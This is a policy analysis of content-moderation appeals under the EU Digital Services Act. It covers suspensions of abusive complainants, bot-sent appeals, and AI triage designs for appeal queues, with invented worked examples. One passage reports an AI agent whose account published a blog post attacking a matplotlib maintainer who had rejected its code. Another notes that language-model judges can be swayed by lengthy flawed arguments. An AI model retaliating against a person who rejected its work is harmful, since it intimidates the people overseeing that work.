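Public bodies handle far fewer cases than platforms do. In the second half of 2025, TikTok decided about as many EU complaints every hour as the European Ombudsman handled in the whole year. The Ombudsman's office has 75 permanent posts, or one for about every 47 complaints a year. If TikTok's hourly rate continued and its 3,738 EU moderators decided all the complaints, each would have more than 8,000 a year on top of their other work. An ombudsman can realistically phone everyone whose complaint is unclear, but a platform could do this only for a small group, such as people who have lost an account.

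People who complain to a tribunal also have to identify themselves, because the tribunal needs to know whose dismissal it is dealing with. That makes repeat complaints easier to spot and gives staff someone to call. A platform may have only a username, and one person can have many usernames.

The law obliges a tribunal to hear cases even when it gets too many. Platforms in the EU have a similar duty under Article 20 of the DSA, which entitles every complainant to a reasoned decision. Where no such law applies, a platform can restrict or abolish appeals, so a surge in AI-written appeals may harm honest users more.

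Misdirection is a bigger problem for the out-of-court bodies than for a platform's own appeals, which users normally file through a button in the app. Appeals Centre Europe found only about half of the disputes it received eligible. Nine certified bodies cover different platforms and languages, so a chatbot could easily recommend the wrong one.

When Facebook removes a video, its reviewers can watch it and read the rule themselves, whatever the appeal cites. This gives platforms an advantage over the Fair Work Commission in dealing with bad writing, because the Commission has to learn from the parties what happened at work and can be misled by a muddled or invented account. Platform reviewers depend much more on the user's explanation when the evidence lies outside the post, as with the Lyon nurse who says she filmed the video at her own hospital.

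## Suspending abusive appellants, and appeals sent by bots

A platform in the EU must give every complainant a reasoned decision. The only exception is in Article 23 of the DSA, which requires the platform to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who keeps filing clearly unfounded ones. The largest platforms reported 1,654,304 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, and YouTube accounted for 92% of them. YouTube's figure probably counts closed appeals, mostly about advertisements, rather than suspended people. There is very little public evidence on how many appeals come from bots.

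### What Article 23 requires

According to the text in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, platforms "shall suspend" the processing of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. They must give a warning first, and the suspension may last only for "a reasonable period of time". A platform that lets an abuser carry on indefinitely therefore breaks the law. The same rule covers people who keep filing baseless reports of illegal content, known as notices.

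Under recital 63 of the DSA, a complaint is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see, without any substantive analysis, that it has no merit. A complaint can therefore be rejected without being manifestly unfounded. If a reviewer rejects the Lyon nurse's complaint after considering whether her hospital video counts as documentation, the complaint was arguable and shouldn't count against her. A seller who contests the removal of an obvious counterfeit by typing random letters has filed a manifestly unfounded complaint.

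The platform must judge each case individually. It has to consider how many manifestly unfounded complaints the person filed in a given period and what proportion of all their complaints these made up. It must also consider the gravity of the misuse and, where it can tell, the person's intention. Article 23 sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't rank these factors, which can conflict. Suppose a rights group files 2,000 complaints in a month, 40 of them manifestly unfounded, while an angry user files eight, all manifestly unfounded. The group has filed five times as many unfounded complaints, but they make up only 2% of its total. If the platform suspended the group, it would probably ignore almost 2,000 complaints the next month that deserved an answer.

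Platforms must also explain their misuse policy in their terms, with examples of what they take into account and the length of a suspension.

Auditors have found that many large platforms do this badly. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the yearly audits of 23 services. In a year, negative opinions rose from 15% to 25% on the duty to suspend people for baseless notices and complaints, and from 10% to 19% on the duty to weigh each case. Some platforms had not suspended people when the DSA and their own policies required it. Others couldn't show that they had decided case by case, or had no effective process for sending warnings. The audits cover abusive posts and notices as well as complaints, so they don't show how often platforms wrongly cut off appellants.

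### How the UK rule differs

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires services to run a procedure for complaints, including those from users whose posts they removed as illegal. Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes of practice that services can follow to comply. The codes allow a service to disregard a manifestly unfounded complaint if it has a policy for identifying such complaints.

The British exception applies to individual complaints, so a user who has filed nine hopeless ones can still expect an answer to a good tenth. In the EU, the exception applies to the person complaining. A platform might therefore ignore the tenth complaint because of the other nine, though it must first have given the user reasoned decisions and a warning.

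The British approach is gentler on people who complain a lot, but it does less to reduce providers' work. A provider still has to look at every complaint, at least briefly, to decide which to disregard. If the provider leaves that decision to software, a user with an unusual but valid argument could have her first complaint disregarded without warning.

### YouTube's 1.5 million suspensions

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 1,516,915 suspensions by YouTube for unfounded appeals, but only 438 for unfounded reports across all the largest platforms. It concludes that platforms suspend far more people for unfounded appeals than for unfounded reports. The ratio, almost 3,800 to one, seems too extreme to reflect how people behave.

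Google's own report on the first half of 2025 suggests another explanation. It separates advertisements from everything else, and it doesn't always count the same thing:

| Service | Complaints received | Count for unfounded complaints |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, without ads | 489,532 | Not applicable |
| Ads on YouTube | 1,716,472 | 114,362 appeals |
| Google Shopping | 1,848,819 | 40,355 users |
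| Google Maps, without ads | 2,168,054 | Not applicable |
| Ads on Maps | 124,640 | 7,731 appeals |

Google gives no figure for YouTube outside advertising because YouTube "does not restrict the ability of users to submit complaints". All the YouTube cases in that half-year were therefore about ads. Google counted the appeals it suspended or didn't process, not the people who sent them.

The 1.5 million figure comes from the next half-year's report. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, this was the first round of reports in a common format. According to the tabulation, several platforms listed ads separately, and the parts were added together where a platform gave no total. If Google kept its earlier way of counting, most of the 1.5 million are appeals about ads. Otherwise, YouTube must have abandoned its policy of not restricting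 complaints and suspended 1.5 million users within six months, which is much harder to believe. This is an inference, because the tabulation doesn't separate YouTube's ads from its videos.

Such a counting rule would explain why YouTube dwarfs every other service. An advertiser who sends 50 more appeals after a suspension would add 50 to YouTube's figure but only one to Google Shopping's. If all the advertisers behind the 1.5 million appeals had sent 50 each, there would be only about 30,000 of them. (The 50 is invented.)

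It wouldn't explain the growth, though. If both figures count appeals about ads, those appeals rose thirteenfold in half a year. Over the same period, all complaints to YouTube, including those about ads, rose from 2.2 million to 7.0 million, while the number that succeeded fell from about 870,000 to about 670,000. Spam networks that appealed in bulk against the removal of their ads would produce this pattern. But Google may also have changed which ads it includes under the new format, or started recording unassessed appeals as rejected.

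A platform could also set a low bar for calling a complaint "unfounded". In its report on the first half of 2025, Google describes abusers as users who "intentionally misuse webforms and processes" by repeatedly filing manifestly unfounded complaints. It flags these users and closes their requests without assessing them. Google doesn't specify how many such complaints lead to a flag, or whether a person or software does the flagging. It gives more detail about people who file baseless legal notices. They typically get a written warning, can be suspended for up to six months, and can appeal the suspension by letter. Google suspended 67 users for filing such notices.

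In the first half of 2025, Google reversed its decision in 36% of the appeals it decided about ads on YouTube. A crude rule, such as closing every third appeal from the same advertiser, would therefore reject many valid ones. If only one in a hundred of the 1.5 million appeals was justified, Google left about 15,000 mistakes uncorrected.

The counting rule is the most convincing explanation for the gap between YouTube and other platforms, and a surge of junk appeals about ads may well account for much of the growth. The published figures can't rule out a low threshold for suspension. Google could resolve most of these questions by publishing how many advertisers it suspended, how many it warned first, and the result of re-examining a random sample of the closed appeals.

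The smaller figure for Google Shopping may deserve more attention because it is a count of users. Google reversed its decision in 73% of the Shopping complaints it decided, yet it suspended 40,355 Shopping users for submitting manifestly unfounded complaints. Perhaps the suspended merchants kept appealing without fixing their listings, while the successful ones fixed theirs first. If so, many of them may have misunderstood what Google wanted rather than intentionally misused the appeals process.

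### When the platform judges its own critics

Under Article 23, the platform judges whether complaints about its own decisions are unfounded. If it repeatedly removes someone's posts by mistake and wrongly rejects her complaint each time, she will look like a serious abuser in its records, by both the number and the proportion of her complaints that were unfounded.

Suppose a platform suspends anyone who loses three complaints in a row. Among its users are 10,000 people who have each had three posts wrongly removed, and all of them complain every time:

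| How the complaints are decided | Chance of losing all three | Wronged users suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers, each wrong 30% of the time | 2.7% | 270 |
| The original model, which repeats its mistake | 100% | 10,000 |

(The figures are invented.) Even with independent reviewers, 270 people lose their right to complain because they were unlucky. With the original model, the platform suspends every wronged user who complains, and can then no longer learn of the fault from their complaints. People whose ordinary posts resemble forbidden ones, such as journalists who cover wars, are most at risk.

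The three-strikes rule in the example would be unlawful, because it treats every lost complaint as manifestly unfounded and ignores the complainant's intention. But it would be easy to automate, and suspended users would find it hard to prove that the platform was using it.

Poor explanations make honest complaints look worse. GFF objects to the generic reasons YouTube gives, and a user who gets only those can write little more than "I broke no rule". GFF adds that asking for clarification often brings no further detail, or a reply only after a long delay. A user who asks again because nobody answered may also look like someone who files repeatedly.

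Automattic's figures for Tumblr show how often confusion can look like abuse. Of users' 7,656 appeals over decisions about their own posts or accounts, 19% were duplicates. Almost all appeals about past reports were invalid, typically because people had used the form to report something new or to file a different appeal. Automattic puts duplicate and invalid appeals in separate categories. A platform that counted them as unfounded would warn, and eventually suspend, people who had picked the wrong form or sent it twice.

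Google's report gives no length for suspensions over unfounded complaints. If they lasted up to six months, as suspensions over unfounded notices do, a seller whose account Google wrongly closed on the first day of a six-month suspension could lose all the time that the DSA gives her to complain. Google also says that users whose accounts it suspended for breaking its rules may, depending on the reason, be unable to use its complaint channels, whether or not they have complained before.

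A suspended complainant can still go straight to an out-of-court dispute settlement body, but this currently does little for YouTube users. Google reports that these bodies decided 12 disputes about YouTube in the first half of 2025. All went against YouTube, and Google implemented none of the decisions. At Appeals Centre Europe, the share of cases in which platforms supply the disputed content has stopped growing.

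Auditors provide another kind of check, but they partly depend on the platform's own reading of the law. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) explains that YouTube has to interpret the DSA's terms and develop its own benchmarks, and that EY gives no opinion on Google's legal determinations. A positive result may therefore mean only that YouTube applied its own definition of abuse consistently. EY treated an error rate above 5% as material for the duties on protecting minors. If the same threshold applied to closed complaints, Google could wrongly close 75,000 of the 1.5 million without exceeding it.

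Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), which covers the year to May 2025, lists no recommendations from the auditors about Article 23. The jump in closed appeals came after that period, so the next audit should be more informative, especially if the auditors re-examine some of the appeals that Google never assessed.

### What is known about automated appellants

Platforms have good reason to expect appeals from bots, but there are hardly any documented cases. Google's figures on unfounded complaints don't separate complaints sent by bots from those sent by people.

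Fake-account networks are the most obvious candidates for sending appeals by bot, since a spammer who loses a thousand accounts has a reason to appeal every ban. Google received 568,273 complaints in the first half of 2025 in a category that includes bans of whole Google accounts, and it reversed only 7% of those it decided. That low rate could come from fake-account networks appealing in bulk, from real people who had broken the rules and appealed anyway, or from reviewers who were too reluctant to restore accounts. Google recorded only three suspensions for unfounded complaints in this category, all over legal removals, so if it did see networks appealing against account bans, it wasn't using Article 23 to stop them.

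The best-documented automated abuse involves notices rather than appeals. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) reports that the company processed 838 unusable copyright notices from a single monitoring firm, Enforcity, in the second half of 2025. According to Automattic, the notices were AI-generated and complained about material that didn't exist on its services, and Enforcity kept sending them after Automattic had repeatedly pointed this out. Automattic suspects that clients pay such firms by the number of reports, justified or not.

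This amounts to fewer than five notices a day from one sender, according to one company, but it does show that someone will automate a free complaint procedure when each filing brings in money. An appeal, however, benefits the filer only if the platform restores the post or account, so a spammer has less reason to send junk and more reason to send whatever seems to work.

On Wikipedia, volunteer administrators decide whether a blocked editor may return, and some of the unblock requests they receive appear to have been written by a language model. An editor who pastes in a chatbot's text has still decided to appeal, like the workers who use ChatGPT at the Fair Work Commission. We can therefore learn little from these requests about programs that appeal without anyone asking them to.

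A dispute in February 2026 came closer to an appeal sent by a bot. A maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent's account published a blog post attacking him. The agent, or whoever was directing it, was contesting a decision, but rejecting code isn't moderating a user's speech, and the complaint was a public post rather than a filed appeal. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of such a post is the agent's own doing and how much its operator asked for.

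This evidence doesn't show whether bots already make up a large share of appeals on any platform. A platform that fails to recognise an automated appeal will count it as an ordinary one. Platforms could at least publish how many appeals came from accounts they later identified as fake.

### Why one appeal per decision doesn't cap the load

Many services let users appeal each decision only once. Google Maps and Google Play don't permit repeat complaints, so Google considers suspensions for unfounded complaints inapplicable there. The limit stops one person from sending the same appeal repeatedly, and it does little harm to honest users if the single review is careful.

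It doesn't limit the total, however. If *A* is the number of accounts and *d* is the number of decisions against each, the platform can receive up to

*A* × *d*

appeals without anyone appealing twice. The platform controls how many appeals it allows per decision, but a spammer who can open new accounts controls *A*. Each new account can also attract new decisions, and each decision comes with a new right to appeal.

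Suspending people who file unfounded complaints helps only somewhat. Suppose the platform stops processing an account's complaints after *k* unfounded ones. The maximum number of junk appeals is then *A* multiplied by *d* or *k*, whichever is smaller. In an invented example, each account has five posts removed, and *k* is 2:

| Accounts | Rule | Maximum junk appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ten appeals per decision | 5,000 |
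| 100 | One appeal per decision | 500 |
| 20,000 | One appeal per decision | 100,000 |
| 20,000 | One per decision, suspension after two | 40,000 |

With 100 accounts, the limit of one appeal per decision cuts the load by 90%. With 20,000 accounts, the platform has to handle 40,000 junk appeals even if it applies both rules perfectly, and send 20,000 warnings, because it is not allowed to suspend anyone without warning them first.

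The suspension rule is hardest on people who can't simply start again, as a spammer with a disposable account can. A photographer with one account and ten years of followers loses her only way to complain to the platform. If she opens a second account to get around the suspension, she starts to look like a spammer.

A high number of appeals isn't proof of abuse. Google Maps received nearly 2.2 million complaints in six months, even though it did not allow repeats, and Google reversed its decision in 61% of the complaints it decided. If Google had dismissed them all as abuse without assessing them, it would have left more than a million of its decisions uncorrected.

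Platforms can try to reduce *A* by making it harder to open accounts or file appeals, for example with identity checks or refundable deposits. They can also count complaints by person, since Article 23 refers to complainants and doesn't mention accounts. If a platform can show that one operator runs 500 accounts, it can reasonably add up the complaints from all of them when deciding whether the operator is abusing the procedure.

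To do that, the platform has to know that the accounts belong together. This is often in dispute, because platforms ban accounts for belonging to a fake network, and some of the people they ban say they have nothing to do with it. If the platform pools all the network's complaints and suspends them all, it rejects those people's appeals by assuming that the ban was right.

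## AI triage of appeals: designs and safeguards compared

Suspending abusive appellants removes some of the junk, but a platform still has to choose which of the remaining appeals a person reads, and when. AI triage is software that makes or supports this choice. The cases so far differ in what filing costs and in how much software does, but in each of them somebody with a good case can end up without a hearing:

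| Case | Who files | What filing costs | What software does | When a person looks | Who can be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law on internal complaints | Users of medium and large platforms | Nothing | May help, but not decide alone | Lawyers disagree | People suspended for unfounded complaints |
| Largest platforms' EU figures | Users, sellers, advertisers | Nothing | Mostly undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed | People whose notice is too vague to answer |
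| Meta's account bans | Banned users | Nothing | Bans accounts; role in appeals disputed | For the final decision, according to Meta | People who cannot log in or explain a hack |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Users and campaign groups | Nothing since the €5 fee ended | Translates posts | In 28% of decisions; the rest were defaults | Users whose content the platform withholds |
| Form on r/pics | Banned members | About five minutes of writing | Holds the appeal back | Once the form is complete | People who give up on the form |
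| Ombudsmen and tribunals | Complainants, many using chatbots | A form, sometimes with citations to check | Little in individual disputes | In nearly every case, after a growing wait | People whom a chatbot sent to the wrong body |
| Google's suspensions | Probably mostly advertisers | Nothing | May flag abusers | Possibly never, after a flag | Flagged users with a good later appeal |

Filing is free in most of these cases, which helps both wronged users and bot operators. The platforms report how many complaints they decided, but little about what software did with each one. So the clearest way to compare designs is to run the same queue of complaints through all of them and use evidence on human reviewers from other fields.

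### One queue, with and without junk

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 appeals, of which 500 are justified because the first decision was wrong. Its triage software sorts them into likely justified and likely unjustified, and gets 90% of each group right. Then bots add 90,000 junk appeals, and the software gets 90% of those right too:

| | Original queue | With 90,000 junk appeals |
|---|---|---|
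| Appeals filed | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals sent to people | 1,400 | 10,400 |
| Justified appeals among them | 450 | 450 |
| Appeals that software stops | 8,600 | 89,600 |
| Justified appeals among them | 50 | 50 |

The software is as accurate as before, but it now sends reviewers more appeals than they would originally have had without it. At five minutes each, reviewers need about 870 hours instead of 117. If they only have time for 1,400 and pick them at random, they will reach about 61 of the 450 justified appeals. In total, about 439 wronged users lose, 50 because the software misjudged their appeals and the rest because no reviewer reached them.

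Real junk may be easier to spot, for instance if thousands of appeals share a phrase or come from accounts opened on the same day. If the software caught 99% of the junk, human reviewers would receive 2,300 appeals. But a spammer can keep rewording an appeal until it gets past the software.

### Ranking only

With ranking only, software sorts the queue and people still read every appeal. Suppose reviewers handle 500 appeals a day. In random order, a justified appeal waits ten days on average. If reviewers start with the 1,400 appeals that the software rates as likely justified, 450 wronged users hear back within three days, while the 50 whose appeals it misjudged wait about eleven days on average.

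With the junk appeals included, the queue takes 200 days to clear. The 450 appeals get an answer within three weeks, but the other 50 wait about 110 days on average. The people who filed those 50 still have a right to human review, but by then it is of little use for a news video. If the platform also closes appeals still unread after 30 days, ranking an appeal low amounts to rejecting it automatically, even though nobody decided that it should.

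A partial fix is to reserve some reviews, say 50 of the 500 each day, for appeals picked at random from the back of the queue. Appeals at the front would wait slightly longer, and the platform would learn what its ranking misses.

Software can also rank cases by how likely moderators are to disagree about them, instead of by the likely outcome. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on moderation logs to find such cases and sent them to a panel. Moderators who tried it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently, though that doesn't show their decisions were more accurate. A panel needs several people per case, so bots that produce ambiguous appeals would use up reviewers' time even faster.

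### Automatic granting with human rejection

A platform can let software grant appeals but leave every rejection to a person, so that nobody loses an appeal without human review. In the original queue, software would grant the 1,400 appeals it classifies as justified and people would review the other 8,600. This would save 14% of the reviewing but restore 950 forbidden posts. With the junk appeals added, the software would wrongly grant 9,950 appeals and people would still have 89,600 to review. Every successful junk appeal would also encourage the bots' operators to send more.

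Using software to grant appeals works much better where most appeals are justified. Google Shopping reversed its decision in 90% of the complaints it decided. Of 10,000 such appeals, equally accurate software would correctly grant 8,100, wrongly grant 100 and leave 1,800 for people to review. But many of Google Shopping's reversals probably depend on new paperwork, such as a safety certificate, and the software would have to recognise fakes.

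Automatic granting suits appeals about matching errors or missing documents when a computer can verify the claim. It is a poor choice for appeals involving threats of violence or suspected networks of fake accounts. In the EU, Article 20(6) of the DSA may require human involvement even when the appeal succeeds.

### Automatic rejection with an audit sample

Much more work disappears if software can reject appeals. In the original queue, people decide 1,400 appeals, and staff re-examine a random sample of the 8,600 that software rejected. (Whether EU law permits this again depends on Article 20(6).)

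A sample of 500 appeals from the rejected pile would contain about three justified ones, an error rate of 0.6%. But the 50 justified appeals in the whole pile are 10% of all the justified appeals that users filed. The platform can't calculate that share from the error rate alone. It has to compare its estimate of the justified appeals in the rejected pile with the 450 that human reviewers received.

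The estimate is also rough. If staff find three wrongly rejected appeals in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 11 to 150, or roughly 2% to 25% of all justified appeals. About one sample in twenty will contain none.

After the flood of appeals, the same 50 wrongly rejected appeals are among 89,600 rejections, so three samples in four will contain none of them. The apparent error rate falls to 0.06%, although just as many wronged users lose their appeals. Staff would have to re-examine more than 5,000 rejections to find about three mistakes again.

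A platform can learn more from the same amount of review by sampling extra cases from groups where mistakes are likely or serious, such as account bans and languages with little training data. It must then weight the results so that these groups don't distort the overall results. It also needs to sample some cases purely at random, or it will never review the software's highest-confidence mistakes.

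Even a good sample is useful only if somebody acts on the findings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft opinions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. They also warn that a company can suppress findings by choosing a small sample, so somebody outside the company should set the sample size in advance.

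The platform can also choose more carefully which cases software may reject. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats this as a question of cost. A second model uses signals in the first model's output to estimate when it is likely to be wrong, and the platform weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of human review. In a simple version, a person should look if

*q* × *L* > *r*,

where *q* is the chance that the rejection is wrong, *L* is the harm a wrong rejection does and *r* is the cost of a review. In the original rejected pile, *q* averages 50 in 8,600. Reviewing the whole pile is therefore worthwhile if a wrong rejection does more harm than 172 reviews cost. That is hard to believe of a deleted comment but easy to believe of a business account. After the flood, the figure is 1,792 reviews. The platform pays for the reviews while the user bears most of the harm, so a platform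 that counts only its own costs will reject too much by machine.

### A recommendation shown to the reviewer

Software can instead recommend an outcome for each appeal and leave the decision to a person. People then review all 10,000 appeals, so the design saves time only if the recommendations make reviews quicker. It helps the 50 misjudged users only if reviewers overrule the software in their cases.

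Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people catch such mistakes. They had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The workers believed that an AI had supplied the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted errors. Workers caught 82% of the typing errors but only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the task's rules to spot.

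Most appeals are about how a rule applies. If reviewers caught 31% of the wrong recommendations, they would help about 16 of the 50 affected users; if they caught 82%, they would help 41. But every worker in the experiment saw suggestions, so the 31% figure may reflect difficult rules as much as deference to a machine.

Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this group rejected fewer suggestions than the rest. They were no less accurate overall, because they also changed fewer figures that were already right. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A platform that makes reviewers write a justification only when they overrule the software should therefore expect them to overrule it less. Requiring the same effort whether reviewers agree or disagree with the software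 would avoid this.

Telling experts that a judgement came from an AI can affect how well they correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told them that the score came from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' own marks stayed 22% further from the objective rating if they thought an AI had produced it. This is worrying for appeals, because a mistaken recommendation to reject one is also too harsh. But the result may not carry over directly, since an expert can partly correct a mark, while a reviewer usually has to grant or reject an appeal outright.

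Good suggestions can make reviewers fairer. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese platform for local businesses. Participants without suggestions showed several biases towards the more powerful side. Suggestions that participants took to be AI-generated weakened or removed most of these biases, though they strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had built the suggestions from real moderators' judgments and made sure they were good, so the experiment doesn't show what bad suggestions would do.

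The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Recent experience may matter too. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. They found no sign that the officials followed algorithmic advice selectively, and suggested that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. None of these experiments used moderators deciding appeals, so a platform would have to measure deference among its own reviewers. It could give them some appeals whose correct outcome has already been established, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and count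 how often they overrule it.

Appellants are unlikely to notice if human reviewers only rubber-stamp an AI's recommendations. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They thought an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared overall when a human had the final say over the algorithm's recommendation, even if the human barely scrutinised it. A platform could therefore make its appeals process look fairer by adding reviewers who simply confirm the AI's recommendations.

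Software can also support reviewers without recommending an outcome. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) proposes an assistive tool for Californian courts handling debt-collection cases. It predicts that debt buyers will use AI to file more claims, and argues that courts must automate some of their own work to support expert review. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar role in appeals, where a language model highlights the relevant parts of the policy for a reviewer. The reviewer still makes the decision, but may get it wrong if the model highlights, for example, the ban on gore and leaves out the exception for documentation.

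### How well language models judge disputes

*Reviewing the Reviewer* reports the most direct test, which concerns sellers' appeals, apparently at Amazon, where two of the paper's three authors work. Its system finds similar past appeals, identifies the checks that settled them, and searches the new file for evidence of each check. If evidence for a crucial check is missing, such as the original invoice, the system requests it instead of guessing.

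On a test set of 27 past appeals, the full system agreed with the senior human reviewer 95.8% of the time, and a language model that saw only the case file agreed 70.8% of the time. The language model alone did hardly better than a rule that granted every appeal, which would have scored 70.4% because the reviewers had granted 19 of the 27.

The scores are also hard to compare because they may be based on different totals. Scores of 95.8% and 70.8% are impossible with 27 cases, but they match 23 and 17 correct out of 24. Another version, which received past cases as plain text, scored 63.0%, which matches 17 out of 27. *Reviewing the Reviewer* concludes that unstructured case history made the model worse, but if the totals differ in this way, the plain-text version and the version that scored 70.8% both got 17 cases right.

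The full system then ran on 136 live appeals and agreed with the reviewers on 132, or 97.1% (the abstract gives 96.3%). It proposed reinstating 47 sellers, and the reviewers reinstated all of them. With so few cases, the true share of wrongful reinstatements could still be about 6%. The detailed results imply that the system proposed rejecting one seller whom the reviewer reinstated. These figures measure agreement with the reviewers, who may also be wrong.

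A larger test comes from Polymarket, where people bet on real-world events and sometimes dispute the result. In one market, with over $200 million in trades, people bet on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He then wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and participants disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit. Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on such disputes.

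Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, put 259 of these disputes to five language models with web search. They ran each model three times and took the majority answer, which agreed with the vote in 71% to 90% of disputes, depending on the model. They don't report how the votes split, so a rule that always answered "no" might have done well too. They told the models to use only information from before the vote, but a model searching the web could still have found the result.

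GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs in only 64% of disputes, so in the rest the outcome could depend on which run counted. Qwen Max did so in 96% but agreed with the vote in 89%, so when it disagreed with the voters, it often did so in every run. Asking that model again would rarely help an appellant it had misjudged. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

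A model that reads appeals may also be swayed by a long argument. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested whether language models respond differently to a counterargument when it comes in a user's reply than when they judge both positions neutrally. All but one accepted it more often in the reply. More detailed reasoning also persuaded the models more often, even when it was flawed. An appellant who uses a chatbot to write a three-page appeal could therefore do better than someone who writes one accurate sentence. Showing the deciding model both positions side by side should help, as should not letting a support chatbot decide an appeal from someone it has been talking to.

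### Training on past outcomes

Platforms have millions of decided appeals that they could use to train triage software, but the outcome of an appeal doesn't show whether it should have succeeded.

Suppose 1,000 past appeals concerned hospital footage, and 400 were justified, but hurried reviewers granted only 100 of those. A model trained on these records will give such appeals a 10% chance of success. If the platform sends people only appeals with at least a 20% chance, the software will reject every future appeal about hospital footage. Tested on the old records, these rejections will look 90% correct, although only 60% are correct under the platform's rules. The next year's records will contain no successful appeals about hospital footage, so retraining on them will lower the predicted chance of success further.

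Recommendations can have the same effect even when people make the decisions. Beck and colleagues point out that people who check AI suggestions also produce the data for training later systems. When a reviewer confirms a wrong recommendation, the mistake enters the records as a human judgment. The records also leave out everyone who never appealed.

To break the cycle, experienced reviewers can decide a random sample of appeals again without seeing the old outcome or the model's score. The sample must include appeals that software rejected. If everyone at the platform misreads the rule in the same way, the second review will repeat the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against tuning a model on a known audit set, because the model will then do better on the audit than on real cases. Decisions from outside bodies whose reviewers have seen the content would make useful test cases.

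### Safeguards within the review

Specific reasons for a decision help users decide whether to appeal and what to say, which reduces pointless and muddled appeals. Giving them also creates more work for the platform and shows spammers a little about what to change. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* suggests using software to catch vague explanations before appellants receive them. The software may be able to tell whether a reason is specific, but not whether it is the real one. *Reviewing the Reviewer* warns that language models may claim that a supplier's documents appear authentic when nobody has verified them. A rejection should therefore name the checks that the reviewer or the software actually made.

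Letting users submit evidence can reverse a decision. In one case from the same paper, the platform penalised a seller after a customer received expired food. The seller supplied purchase records, an independent inspection confirmed that the warehouse stored the food properly, and reviewers contacted the supplier. There had been one defect in about 4,500 transactions. The seller won after 107 days. Evidence rules are hardest on people who have no paperwork, so asking for one named document is fairer than a general demand for proof. Because AI can forge invoices, records that the platform already holds, such as login histories, are more useful than most uploads.

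A different model can find some of the appeals that the first one misjudged. Suppose it re-examines the 8,600 rejections and flags 30 of the 50 justified appeals, along with 5% of the others. Reviewers get 458 extra appeals and can correct up to 30 wrong rejections. Reviewing the same number at random would find about three. But if both models were trained on the same records, they will make many of the same mistakes, and the second will find far fewer than 30. Random human review is still needed to find the mistakes that both models make. A human reviewer who had no part in the first decision offers similar protection, but this takes more staff time because somebody new has to learn the case.

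Deadlines stop a platform from leaving appeals unanswered, but they can also push reviewers to hurry. This hurts people with good cases most, because their appeals can take more checking. In the sellers' appeals, successful cases had needed an average of 4.9 checks and the others 2.0. If the platform has to grant every appeal it doesn't decide in time, bots can win by flooding the queue, but if it may reject those appeals, honest users lose because of the platform's delay. Restoring harmless-looking posts while the appeal is pending would relieve some of the pressure. Deadlines for appellants mostly burden people who are ill, travelling or locked out of their accounts, since bots can easily file on time.

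### Limits on filing

A filing cap stops one account from sending thousands of appeals, but a spammer can get round it by opening more accounts, just as they can with the limit of one appeal per decision. With a cap of five a month, 18,000 accounts could still send all 90,000 junk appeals. The cap also burdens sellers who have large catalogues, groups that report hate speech and people whose ordinary posts the software keeps removing. Moving extra appeals to a slower queue would be kinder than refusing them.

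Refundable deposits make bulk filing expensive, even for someone with unlimited accounts. Wen and colleagues describe a similar system at Polymarket, where anyone who proposes a market's result has to post a bond, and the result stands unless somebody disputes it within a set period. If a platform took a €5 deposit for each appeal and returned it only to people who won, somebody with a 70% chance of winning would lose €1.50 on average. A spammer with a 1% chance would lose an average of €4.95 per appeal, or €445,500 on 90,000 appeals.

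People with no money to spare or no bank card can't pay a deposit, even one they would probably get back. A spammer with a 5% chance of recovering an account worth €200 would still pay. A platform that kept lost deposits would earn money by rejecting appeals, so the deposits should go to someone else. Returning the deposit unless the appeal was manifestly unfounded would be gentler on honest people who lose. EU law makes internal complaints free, so a platform probably couldn't require a deposit for them in the EU.

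Proof of personhood means showing that a real and distinct person is behind an account, for example with an identity document or a credential from a trusted third party. It makes it much harder for one operator to use 18,000 accounts, and it makes a cap effective by letting the platform count people instead of accounts. But it doesn't stop a real person from using a chatbot to write hopeless appeals, and spammers can pay people to lend their identities. The burden falls on people without documents and on those with good reason to hide their names, such as activists and victims of stalking. A credential that confirms the holder is a real person without revealing their identity would reduce the danger for people who need to hide their names. Businesses and organisations would need a separate route.

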